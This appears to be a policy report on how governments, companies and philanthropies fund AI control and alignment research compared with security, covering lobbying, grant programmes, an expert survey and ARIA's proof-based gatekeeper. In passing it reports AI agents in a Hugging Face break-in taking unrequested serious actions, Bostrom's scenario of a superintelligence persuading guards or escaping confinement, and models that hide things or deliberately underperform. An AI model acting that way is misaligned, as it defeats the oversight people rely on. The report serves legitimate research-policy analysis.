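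OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Washington in June 2026 to ask Congress for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Opposes US Approval For AI Model Releases* reports that he also opposed any rule requiring government approval before a company releases a model. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and such a rule could have delayed its products. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a request for the capacity to evaluate models without the authority to block them.

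OpenAI wanted the department to hire experts in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, among other subjects. Misuse by people is the main concern in at least the first two. A testing centre that hired along these lines could grow tenfold without adding anyone who studies deceptive models, although OpenAI's list did not exclude such researchers.

Three weeks after the visit, a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what the centre was getting. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that in July Obernolte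 cited the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that the centre's work was urgent. The break-in, an accident caused by OpenAI, may have helped the centre's case more than OpenAI's lobbying did.

None of this had raised the centre's budget by November, according to ABC News. OpenAI's position had also changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that in September the company asked for binding national rules, including mandatory evaluations before a model's release. That makes it harder to argue that OpenAI supported government testing only to avoid regulation. But a large company can also gain from binding rules, for instance if smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

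Lobbying totals would not show how much vested interests influence funding priorities. US lobbyists must report their spending every quarter and list the issues they worked on, but they don't have to break the spending down by issue. A company's total for 2025 or 2026 therefore can't show how much it spent asking for a testing budget and how much it spent opposing a licence. Britain's register of consultant lobbyists contains no spending figures and leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists.

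### Co-funding, credits and access

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth. It has a stake in the research because it can use the results, and its vice-president of research said the project "complements our internal alignment work". Companies can also influence the project through its advisory board, whose seven members include a scientist from Google DeepMind, according to the UK government.

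OpenAI's gift probably increased the number of grants in the first round without changing their subject. AISI published the call in July 2025, and the government announced the gift on the same day as the grants, seven months later, long after applicants had chosen their topics. At an average of £450,000 each, it would fund about 12 grants. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already backing the project and had more opportunity to influence its design, though nothing public shows that they did.

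The effect could be larger in later rounds. AISI tests OpenAI's models, and if it hopes for another £5.6 million from the company, it has a reason to avoid projects that would embarrass OpenAI, even if OpenAI never asks it to. The worry is reasonable, but there is no known case of AISI turning down a project for this reason.

Critics of these arrangements can have vested interests too. In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost welcomes the investment but warns Britain against depending on foreign technology giants and calls for national control over the infrastructure that holds AI data. Boost runs Civo, a British company that rents out such infrastructure, though his argument may still be right.

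Companies also give products instead of money. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This sum is not comparable to the initiative's £165 million of public money, because it is a maximum and because a credit probably costs the company less than its face value, since the company pays only for the computing power. The credits also get government scientists used to the donors' products, which they may go on paying for once the credits run out.

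Credits are more useful for research that uses AI than for research on whether AI is safe. A biologist can use them to screen thousands of protein designs, but they are of little use to someone looking for hidden goals in a model, because ordinary credits don't buy access to its weights. The biosecurity initiative was the largest item in the government's AI security package. The credits may have made it more attractive to ministers, but ministers may equally have chosen the subject first and then asked the companies to contribute.

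Control of access to AI models can matter more than money. In spring 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Canada, France, Japan and several other countries have similar institutes, but even a well-funded one could not have studied Mythos without Anthropic's permission.

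This gives a company influence over which public research is possible, whatever a government wants to fund. The company also has a stake in the choice, since a favourable report from a respected institute helps to sell the model. Anthropic's decision clearly affected who could do the testing. Whether it also affected AISI's later funding is unknown, although the attention AISI got for its findings is unlikely to have reduced it.

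### People who change jobs

The US centre competes for staff with companies that pay much more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House committee in July that the centre should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which presumably means many would return to industry. A tester who hopes to work for OpenAI in two years has a reason not to offend it. But the same tester may have trained large models and may know where to look for problems better than a career official would.

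Most potential recruits work in industry. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, but by 2020 almost 70% did. A government that refused to hire anyone with industry experience would be choosing from a small and shrinking group.

In the clearest recent case of staff movement in Britain, researchers left AISI's Alignment team to help found the nonprofit Sequent. Their departure may be one reason the second round of alignment grants did not open. If so, it affected public spending on control research more than any known arrival from a company.

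### Industry's weight in academic AI

Companies could also influence public funding indirectly, through the academics who advise governments and review proposals. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a *Science* article in which Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry increasingly dominates the computing power, data and skilled people that AI research needs. Industry's apparent dominance in academic research varies with the measure used.

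| What researchers counted | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that acknowledge money from industry | 10% | Ten leading AI conferences, 2018–2022 |
| Papers funded by public or non-profit bodies | 51% | The same |
| Papers with a co-author from industry | 38% | Leading AI conferences, 2020 |
| Professors who have ever had a grant or award from a large technology company | 52% | Computer scientists with known funding at four universities |
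| Professors with any past financial tie to one, including jobs and student funding | 84% | The same universities |

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers. Industry's share rose from under 1% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The true share is probably higher, because some authors don't name their funders. Even so, public and non-profit bodies funded about five times as many papers as industry did, so they still have considerable power over what academics study. About 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. This may be because companies choose researchers who are already successful.

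The figures for professors come from Abdalla and Abdalla, who looked up the published CVs of computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could not determine the funding of 118 of the 267 professors, so the share who had received company money could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. They counted a professor who received one award fifteen years ago the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google today.

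Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 58% of those with known funding had received money from companies. The figure for everyone working on AI was also 58%, so the companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general rather than sought out potential critics.

Later papers have made these results sound broader than they are. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites Abdalla and Abdalla for the claim that "the large majority of AI researchers" have received money from big technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla studied four elite universities and warn against generalising from them. They also found that ten of 17 opinion pieces on the ethics of AI in *Nature* and *Science* (59%) had an author with financial ties to such a company. Gnewuch and Ruas repeat the 59% figure as a finding about top AI journals.

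None of these counts shows that company money changed anyone's conclusions, but it can have an effect without doing so. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views already suit it and then leaves them alone. Suppose 50 researchers think the main danger of AI is criminals who misuse it, another 50 think it is the way companies build their models, and each publishes one paper a year. If companies fund 20 of the first group, who then publish three papers a year each, that group's share of the papers rises from 50% to 64% without anyone changing their mind or writing anything false.

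Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe "industrial distraction", in which a company funds sound research on causes of a harm other than its own product. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for studies of how sitting too much contributes to obesity. An AI company could similarly fund research on hackers, drawing attention away from the design of its models. Public funding would then shift toward computer security as reviewers and officials picked up the emphasis of the published research. This is a plausible cause of drift, but the Alignment Project is evidence against it, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all contributed to research on how models themselves go wrong.

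### The charge against philanthropies

Some critics blame philanthropies rather than companies. They argue that donors who fear AI could kill everyone persuaded governments to worry about hypothetical disasters, which drew attention and money away from harms people already suffer, such as discrimination in hiring and lending.

A donor who sincerely fears disaster gains nothing from useless research, so that fear is not in itself a vested interest. But the donor's staff have careers in the field, and its grantees depend on its money. Even donors with nothing to gain can distort public priorities. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) uses a definition of regulatory capture (the steering of regulation by particular interests) that includes intellectual and ideological dominance as well as financial pressure.

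NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is the best-documented channel. NSF chose the winners itself and barred the philanthropies' employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. These rules limited the donors' influence over which projects were funded, but not over the earlier decision to create the programme. If NSF added $15 million to Open Philanthropy's $5 million, the gift helped direct about $7.5 million a year of public money to the subject. That is less than 1% of what NSF was spending on AI research, but nearly half of the roughly $16 million a year that the Federation of American Scientists' estimates imply for fairness.

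It is unclear whether fairness research lost anything, since NSF might otherwise have spent the $7.5 million on faster algorithms. Most of the programme's first projects were also about preventing present-day accidents rather than disasters from advanced AI. Fairness research had outside funding too, through a $20 million programme that Amazon and NSF paid for jointly. Abdalla and Abdalla treat that programme as an example of a company improving its image. Anyone who objects to Open Philanthropy's gift because it influenced NSF's priorities should object to Amazon's for the same reason.

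Politics can explain recent funding decisions in both Britain and the United States without any influence from philanthropists. In Britain, AISI stopped working on bias in February 2025, and five months later it launched an alignment fund whose backers came to include philanthropies such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Critics can cite this sequence as a sign of philanthropic influence, but the government said it dropped the bias work to focus on security, and ministers had political reasons to prioritize crime and weapons over bias. In the United States, NSF cancelled grants on diversity and misinformation because a new administration opposed that work.

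Companies may also have contributed to the neglect of present harms. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that policymakers overlook two such harms, addiction to AI products and the loss of skills among people who rely on them. It says think tanks, charities and academics also try to influence policy, but its main complaint is that corporations have too much say in what counts as a safety problem. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot for longer has a direct financial interest in addiction to it going unstudied.

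The critics' best argument concerns the years before these programmes existed, when philanthropies paid for papers, institutes and training on extreme risks while governments took little interest. So when ministers began to look for advice in 2023, many of the available specialists came from the community these donors had funded. This influence would not appear in any budget, and critics could fairly complain if officials heard from nobody else. But the same pattern would appear if the donors had recognised an important problem early.

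The federation's count of NSF grants offers a partial test, since philanthropic spending on extreme risks grew over the same years. The analysts found no clear trend in the share going to fairness research, but their small yearly samples could have missed a large fall, and the data end before governments became seriously interested in extreme risks. A count that continued to 2026 could show whether the share fell, but researchers would still have to separate the influence of donors from that of two governments that had turned against fairness research.

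## Is control research neglected?

People who call control research neglected usually mean that governments should spend more on it. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The control problem is distinct from computer security, so a budget for one does not automatically cover the other.
2. Failing to solve it would be very costly.
3. AI companies will not pay for enough of the right work.
4. Public money for AI research mostly goes elsewhere.
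5. More money would buy useful progress.

If each of the five premises is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. A one in three chance of preventing a very large loss can still be worth paying for. Premises can also be partly true. If security research solved half of the control problem as a by-product, the case for a separate budget would be weaker but would not disappear.

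### Where the argument came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the control problem widely known with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do" (quoted in Agar, 2016, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*). A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in many fields. Bostrom argued that an AI system near human level could improve itself very quickly, that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that human extinction is therefore a plausible default outcome. He also doubted that people could keep such a system confined, because it might persuade a guard to release it or send radio signals by moving the electrons in its own circuits.

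By Agar's account, Bostrom thought that failure would be very harmful and that ordinary containment would not prevent it. He proposed delaying human-level AI until somebody had solved the problem, which is a demand on developers rather than an argument about research budgets.

GiveWell's 2015 review, published for the project that became Open Philanthropy, came closer to an argument about funding. GiveWell discussed loss of control separately from cyberattacks and AI weapons, though it thought those two might be as important and had received less analysis. It considered it plausible that technical research would reduce the risk of losing control. It also noted that more than 300 applicants had asked the Future of Life Institute for nearly $100 million, about ten times what Elon Musk had given.

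GiveWell worried that other people would do the most important research anyway once the risks became more imminent, which would make early grants redundant. One of its two main advisers on the subject was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. GiveWell did not argue that companies would underfund the work. That claim is central to Kraprayoon's 2025 memo, but the memo calls for a single programme covering hardware security as well as the behaviour of AI systems.

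| Premise | Bostrom, as Agar presents him | GiveWell, 2015 | Kraprayoon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct from security | Largely | Yes, but also worried about AI weapons and cyberattacks | No, one programme for both |
| Failure very costly | Yes, possibly extinction | Yes, though very uncertain | Yes, for public safety and national security |
| Companies will not fund enough | No | No | Yes |
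| Public money goes elsewhere | No | Only that few specialists worked on it | Only that research lags behind AI development |
| More money would help | No | Plausibly | Yes |

### Three claims in one word

"Neglected" can mean that control research receives little money, that it receives too little, or that it loses money to security. People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the others.

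Showing that control research receives little funding requires defining it, counting the money it gets and comparing that with a larger total. Available figures suggest that it received at most a few per cent of NSF's AI research money from 2018 to 2022, so the claim is fairly well supported for that agency in those years.

A field that receives little funding may not deserve more. Agar gives the example of fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, a problem with no realistic prospect of a solution, and no government is wrong to spend nothing on that. To show that control research receives too little, one has to argue that the next million pounds would do more good there than in its best alternative use, and that claim needs all five premises.

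Showing that control research loses money to security requires evidence of a trade-off, such as a memo in which officials move money from one to the other, and not just a bigger security budget. There is no public evidence of such a trade-off in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, the missing second round of the Alignment Project or the British package of October 2026. The claim may be true of particular decisions, but it has the least evidence of the three claims. The argument for more funding doesn't depend on it, since someone can think security deserves its full budget and still want more for control research.

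### Spillover from security

A government that spends heavily on security may already be funding some control research under another name, since some defences work against both human intruders and AI systems. Even a small overlap could amount to a large sum. If 5% of a £100 million security programme helped with the control problem, that would be £5 million, enough for 11 average grants from the Alignment Project.

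Anthropic's recent precautions are an example of this overlap. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It built the clusters mainly to stop hackers from stealing model weights. But an AI agent working inside the company could presumably have exploited some of those security issues too, and a restricted cluster should be harder for a model to leave.

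But the overlap contributes little to alignment research, so spillover is a poor reason not to fund it separately. Even for containment, a security team that considers only human attackers may give an AI agent all the access it requests.

### Harms that are already here

Another objection is that governments should address known harms before funding research on disasters that may never happen. For example, Bengio and colleagues (2026) report that friendlier chatbots give more unsafe medical advice, which is a problem in products people use today. Researchers can measure this problem, fix it and measure it again.

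The usual reply is to compare expected benefits. For a harm that might happen, the yearly benefit of research is

expected benefit = p × L × r

where p is the chance of the harm in a given year, L the loss if it happens, and r the share of the risk that the research removes. Suppose a certain harm costs £100 million a year and a research programme would reduce it by a tenth, saving £10 million. An AI disaster with a 1% chance each year would cost £50 billion. If a programme of the same price removed 1% of that risk, it would be worth £5 million a year and the certain harm should come first. If it removed 3%, it would be worth £15 million and the order would reverse. All these numbers are invented, and for real control research nobody knows r to within a factor of three, or even ten.

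Agar disputed the estimate of p. He argued that Bostrom's thought experiments support the claim that we could do little about a superintelligence bent on human extinction if one existed, but not the claim that AI progress is likely to produce one. He expected machines to gradually acquire the ability to plan and act, and thought the first capable agents would probably be friendly. GiveWell considered similar uncertainties but concluded that plausible risks with extremely large stakes justify preparation. Agar and GiveWell disagree less about funding than they seem to, because Agar was arguing against delaying AI, which would cost society far more than a research programme.

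The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits parts of both views. The agents were far from superintelligent, as Agar would have predicted, and people had time to respond. But the agents also took serious actions that nobody had asked for. The premise that failure would be harmful therefore no longer depends on imagining a superintelligence, though the failures so far have done little damage compared with a large cyberattack. The case for expecting much bigger losses still rests on reasoning about future systems.

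### What companies spend

The claim that companies will not fund enough control research was easier to make in 2015, when hardly any company funded it. The most useful recent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

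Turning this into money requires another number that Anthropic has not broken down. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Much of this went on serving customers. If R is the share that went on research and development, and the July week was typical, then

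safety computing = 0.06 × R × $8.95 billion = $537 million × R

over six months. If R was 10%, Anthropic spent about $54 million on computing for safety work. If it was 50%, it spent about $269 million. The Alignment Project's entire first round was £27 million, or about $36 million at 2025 exchange rates.

However, "safety work" is broader than control research and presumably includes safeguards against criminals. If a fifth of it was control research, the range falls to $11 million to $54 million, which could be less or more than the Alignment Project's funding. None of these sums includes salaries, so the true totals are higher. The estimate also covers only one week at one company, and the company made the estimate itself. Anthropic has said outside evaluators will monitor such figures in future.

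Staff numbers also mix categories. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Mathur adds that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others. A hundred technical employees is a large addition to a small field, but there is no breakdown of how many will protect weights from hackers and how many will study what the models are inclined to do.

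Investors' money is even harder to classify. Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion. The company says it aims to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Counting the $8 billion as funding for control research would make the field look well funded, though most of the money may go into making a more capable system.

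Other observers stress that safety's share remains small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (March 2026) estimated that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and compared the investment in their jobs to a rounding error. That was before Anthropic's transfers, but 6% of research computing is still a small share, and the sum looks large only when compared with public grants.

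Spending also differs between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover more than control research and come from an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, but they are a reason not to treat Anthropic's figure as typical. If a careless company builds a dangerous system, its competitors' research helps only if they publish it and the careless company uses it.

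### Enough of the right work

Agar compared the control problem to building longer-range batteries for electric cars. Nobody in 2016 knew exactly how to build them, but he expected continued battery research to find a way. If he is right, companies will solve the control problem as they improve their products, since an agent that ignores instructions is a bad product.

Even if the battery comparison holds, someone has to pay the designers. A driver also notices a flat battery, whereas a customer may not notice that a model has hidden something. The 2025 *Expert Survey* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, points out that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities in order to satisfy regulators. This gives them less reason to fund ways of catching models that deliberately underperform, although Anthropic has done some work on this.

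Anthropic's corporate form gives it more freedom than most companies have to pay for such work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. But this requirement does not set a minimum for safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An investor prospectus is a natural place to play this down, and the training delay five weeks later did involve some sacrifice.

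If companies do spend too little, a public grant isn't necessarily the best remedy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on making AI more capable. A regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting the loss of service to customers and the delay to new capabilities. In the main version of the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Taking computing power from capability research as well reduces the chance by at most one more percentage point.

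These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the model highlights computing power, which grants can hardly buy. A tenth of Anthropic's computing bill for half a year is almost $900 million, so a government that wanted companies to move a tenth of their computing power into safety research would need a rule or an agreement.

### Adding to company money or replacing it

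Economists say that public money crowds out private money when a company stops paying for something because the government has started to. If a government awards a grant G, the research it adds is

added research = G − w + m

where w is what the company withdraws from the same work and m is what it moves from there to other control research. Suppose a government gives a university £1 million to build monitors for AI agents, and a company then cancels £600,000 of its own work on monitors. If the company spends the savings on marketing, the grant has added £400,000 of research. If it moves £400,000 of the savings to work on deceptive models, the grant has added £800,000.

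Crowding out is most likely for tools that companies need soon, such as monitors and sandboxes. Kraprayoon's proposed consortium runs this risk. Companies would supply computing credits and access to their models. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' deployment challenges, and the companies would keep full commercial rights to the results. These terms should attract companies, but some would presumably have paid for the work themselves. Access to the models could still make the bargain worthwhile.

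Companies are least likely to fund theory with distant benefits and tests that might embarrass a developer. In AI control, philanthropic grants came before company involvement, which suggests that outside money can draw companies into a field. *Expert Survey* reports that Redwood Research developed the approach with money from Open Philanthropy and two other philanthropic funders, and that Google DeepMind and AISI staff later endorsed it. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on AI control from the three leading companies up to July 2024.

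Companies also contributed to the Alignment Project, which looks like the opposite of crowding out, unless they would have given academics the same money anyway. There seems to be no good estimate of w or m for control research, so a funder has to judge each topic by whether a company would need the result within a year or two.

### The public share

The premise that most public money for AI research goes to work other than control is the most likely of the five to be true. It is also the least informative, because it would be true under any sensible budget.

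The British state no longer looks like a minor funder compared with philanthropy. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, its own main funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. ARIA announced £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme the same year. ARIA's figure covers several years, so the two are not directly comparable. Philanthropic funding was also growing. *Expert Survey* describes a $40 million Open Philanthropy call that closed in April 2025 and covered 21 research areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

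The claim that governments ignore the control problem is therefore out of date. An argument that they spend too little has to be based on what additional funding could achieve.

### People and testable questions

More funding does little good without suitable people to spend it. The number of applications is weak evidence of how many such people there are, because a large grant attracts applicants whether or not they have good ideas. The Alignment Project's shortlist is better evidence, because AISI had already screened those proposals. If all 41 proposals that it shortlisted but did not fund had been good enough, funding them at the average grant would have taken about £18 million more. This suggests the field could have used perhaps £45 million in that round, but not several hundred million.

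The limit should rise as people move into the field. The first people Anthropic moved to safety and security came mainly from the teams that train and run its models, so engineers with general machine-learning skills can evidently do at least some of the work. A company can reassign them in a week, whereas a university has to hire them away from much better-paid jobs. Of the 31 respondents to *Expert Survey* who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent. A shortage of people can therefore be partly due to a lack of money. But if a government doubles its grants while the number of qualified researchers stays the same, much of the increase may go to raising their pay.

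Some questions may also be too vague for grant-funded research to make progress on. GiveWell noted in 2015 that machine learning had advanced much further in acquiring knowledge than in acquiring appropriate goals. Ten years later, the experts in the survey rated "eliciting latent knowledge" 4.25 out of 5 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. The term means extracting information a model has learned even when its training discourages reporting it. The experts were more optimistic about monitoring agents, which researchers can test by planting a bad action and checking whether the monitor catches it.

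### What experts would fund

The International AI Safety Report is of limited help in ranking research. *Expert Survey* notes that the 2025 edition described the field but did not try to rank research directions. The 2026 edition again summarizes the evidence. The institute designed its own survey to provide a ranking. It divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published on those areas, to rate the ones they knew. Fifty-three replied between December 2024 and March 2025.

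They rated each area from 1 to 5 for agreement with two statements. One was that solving its central problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey multiplies the two averages:

promise = importance × tractability

The table shows the five highest-ranked areas and five others that bear on the choice between control research and security.

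| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Main source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | Any |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | People |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | The AI system |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | The AI system |
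| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 | Both |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | The AI system |
| Security of model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 | Mostly people |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | The AI system |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | Mostly people |
| Stopping models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 | The AI system |

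The surveyed experts rated control research highly, particularly tests and monitors. They were less hopeful about the deeper alignment problems, at least at this level of funding. Fifty-two of the 53 rated at least one area highly on both questions, which supports the premise that funding would help. But people who work on a subject are likely to be optimistic about it, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own specialities.

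The exact ranking means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth. Two areas in the published top 15 also score below the survey's cut-off of 4 for tractability. Half of the respondents were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government. The respondents answered more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, which might have changed their views on how urgent it is to contain agents.

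The experts gave security engineering low scores because they thought it needed more than $10 million, not because they thought it unimportant. The survey recommends larger programmes lasting two to five years. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* similarly concludes that the most important security work tends to need action by governments or other large institutions. Irregular is a security company and stands to gain from such programmes, but its conclusion is more credible because the survey's respondents, mostly machine-learning researchers, reached a similar one.

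Security could therefore deserve a larger budget than control research even if control research is the better use of the next $10 million. The difference matters for proposals such as Kraprayoon's suggestion that US agencies could start by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research funds to assurance and security together. NSF spends an estimated sum of nearly $800 million a year on AI research, so it would move about $40 million to $80 million. The lower amount could pay for four of the survey's $10 million programmes on deception or monitoring, or it could all go to one project to secure data centres.

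## Ways to keep funding on its purpose

Funding can drift because applicants relabel their work, reviewers prefer familiar projects, funders redefine their terms, or funders quietly move the money. Each proposed remedy works better against some of these causes than others.

| Remedy | Works mainly against | Where someone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow call with exclusions | Relabelling | The Alignment Project |
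| Earmark or fixed share | Moved money | Congress's instructions to NIST |
| Programme manager with discretion | Reviewers' preferences | ARIA's Safeguarded AI |
| Expert board or mixed panel | Reviewers' preferences, redefined terms | The Alignment Project, AI Forge |
| Prize | Relabelling, reviewers' preferences | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge |
| Published classification of grants | All four, by exposing them | The Federation of American Scientists' sample |
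| Longer budget | Moved money | AISI's planned budget to 2030 |

### Narrow calls and exclusions

A funder can exclude an adjacent field by naming it, but other adjacent fields can still receive the money. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call excluded computer security, and none of the first projects was in that field, though the call's other conditions may also have contributed. But most of the awards went to teams that worked on robots, vehicles and other machines.

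The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defined the Alignment Project by the problem that research should address, and it checks grantees' work after making the award. It pays them monthly in arrears, provided they report on agreed milestones, and compares their final report with the agreed outcomes. A team that had relabelled its drone research as alignment would soon have to show some work on alignment. But the same rule could penalise an honest team whose method doesn't work, unless AISI lets it change the milestones.

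A narrow call may also attract too few good applicants, because changing fields is difficult. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invited applications from people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject, and gave shortlisted teams four weeks to improve their proposals with an expert sponsor. This help could also make work relabelled to fit the call more convincing, so AISI gave the final assessment to a panel independent of the sponsors.

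### Earmarks and fixed shares

An earmark stops officials from spending the money elsewhere only if it sets a minimum. The $10 million that Congress allowed for CAISI is a maximum. Congress also assigned it to an institution rather than a research problem, so NIST could spend all of it without funding any control research.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal for a fixed share. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, comparable to their spending on AI capabilities. For NSF, a third would be about $267 million a year, more than twice what the Federation of American Scientists' figures imply for trustworthy AI.

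The proposal would raise spending on AI risk research as a whole, but it would do little to protect control research. Bengio and colleagues count work on honesty and oversight, but also work on bias, robustness, and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. A government could reach the proposed third without funding a single project on deceptive models. Almost all of Britain's £415 million package of October 2026 would count. Bengio and colleagues made the category broad deliberately, because they argue that present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions.

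A fixed share also gives agencies a reason to be loose about which grants they count as safety research. An agency under pressure to reach a third would probably start by counting grants for which safety is only a secondary aim.

The value of a percentage pledge also depends on which total it is a percentage of. Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years. If the company's total computing power later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

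Gan's model gives some support to fixed shares. Among the rules Gan tested, a regulator that commits to constant shares of computing power before knowing how safety research works loses little compared with one that knows, unless safety work also makes AI more capable. This exception is serious because outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from capability research.

### The advice to NSF

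National AI strategies made trustworthiness a goal in 2016 and again in 2019, without a clear rise in its share of NSF's grants. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that NSF could:

1. open more programmes on specific problems in trustworthy AI, and expand them to a significant fraction of its AI budget;
2. ask every AI applicant how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and tell reviewers to favour projects that do;
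3. publish a letter inviting proposals or ideas for new research directions;
4. encourage or require researchers to follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks;
5. pay particular attention to large models such as GPT-4.

Asking every applicant for a statement on trustworthiness would probably encourage relabelling, since one takes almost no effort to write. NIST's framework could change how researchers work without changing what they study. The focus on large models looks more useful against drift because reviewers can easily check for it. It would have excluded most of the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects, although it would still admit work on outsiders who attack chatbots.

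AI Forge matches parts of this advice, since it is a focused programme on advanced AI and NSF co-leads it. It even more closely resembles the consortium under DARPA and NSF that Kraprayoon's memo proposed the month before the White House published its Action Plan. But the programme grew out of the Action Plan, and these similarities don't show that NSF adopted either set of recommendations. It is unclear whether NSF has acted on the federation's other suggestions.

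### A manager who can change course

ARIA's programme directors can choose their projects and also revise their plans substantially, as happened with the agency's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, explained the original plan. A safety test puts a limited number of questions to a model, so it cannot rule out bad behaviour in situations nobody tried. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a guarantee of the form

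P(harm | system, c) ≤ p for every c in C

where C is the set of all plausible conditions in which the system might start work, and p is a limit that people have agreed to accept. AI models would help experts describe a power grid, for example, in mathematical terms, including what counts as harm. Other models would look for a proof that an AI controller stays within the limit, and a program simple enough for people to verify would check the proof.

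Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". It passes the adversary test because the proof holds even if the controller has bad intentions, as long as the description of the grid is right. One strand of the programme was to build the mathematical tools, another to develop the machine learning, and a third to try the results on real problems.

| When | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
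| Late 2025 | ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand and moved the money to tools | AI had advanced faster than expected, so companies would soon supply many of the abilities anyway |
| Early 2026 | It dropped a planned call on physical systems and shifted applications toward cybersecurity | Faster AI progress made secure software more urgent |
| Early 2026 | Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser | Dalrymple chose to change roles after setting up the programme |
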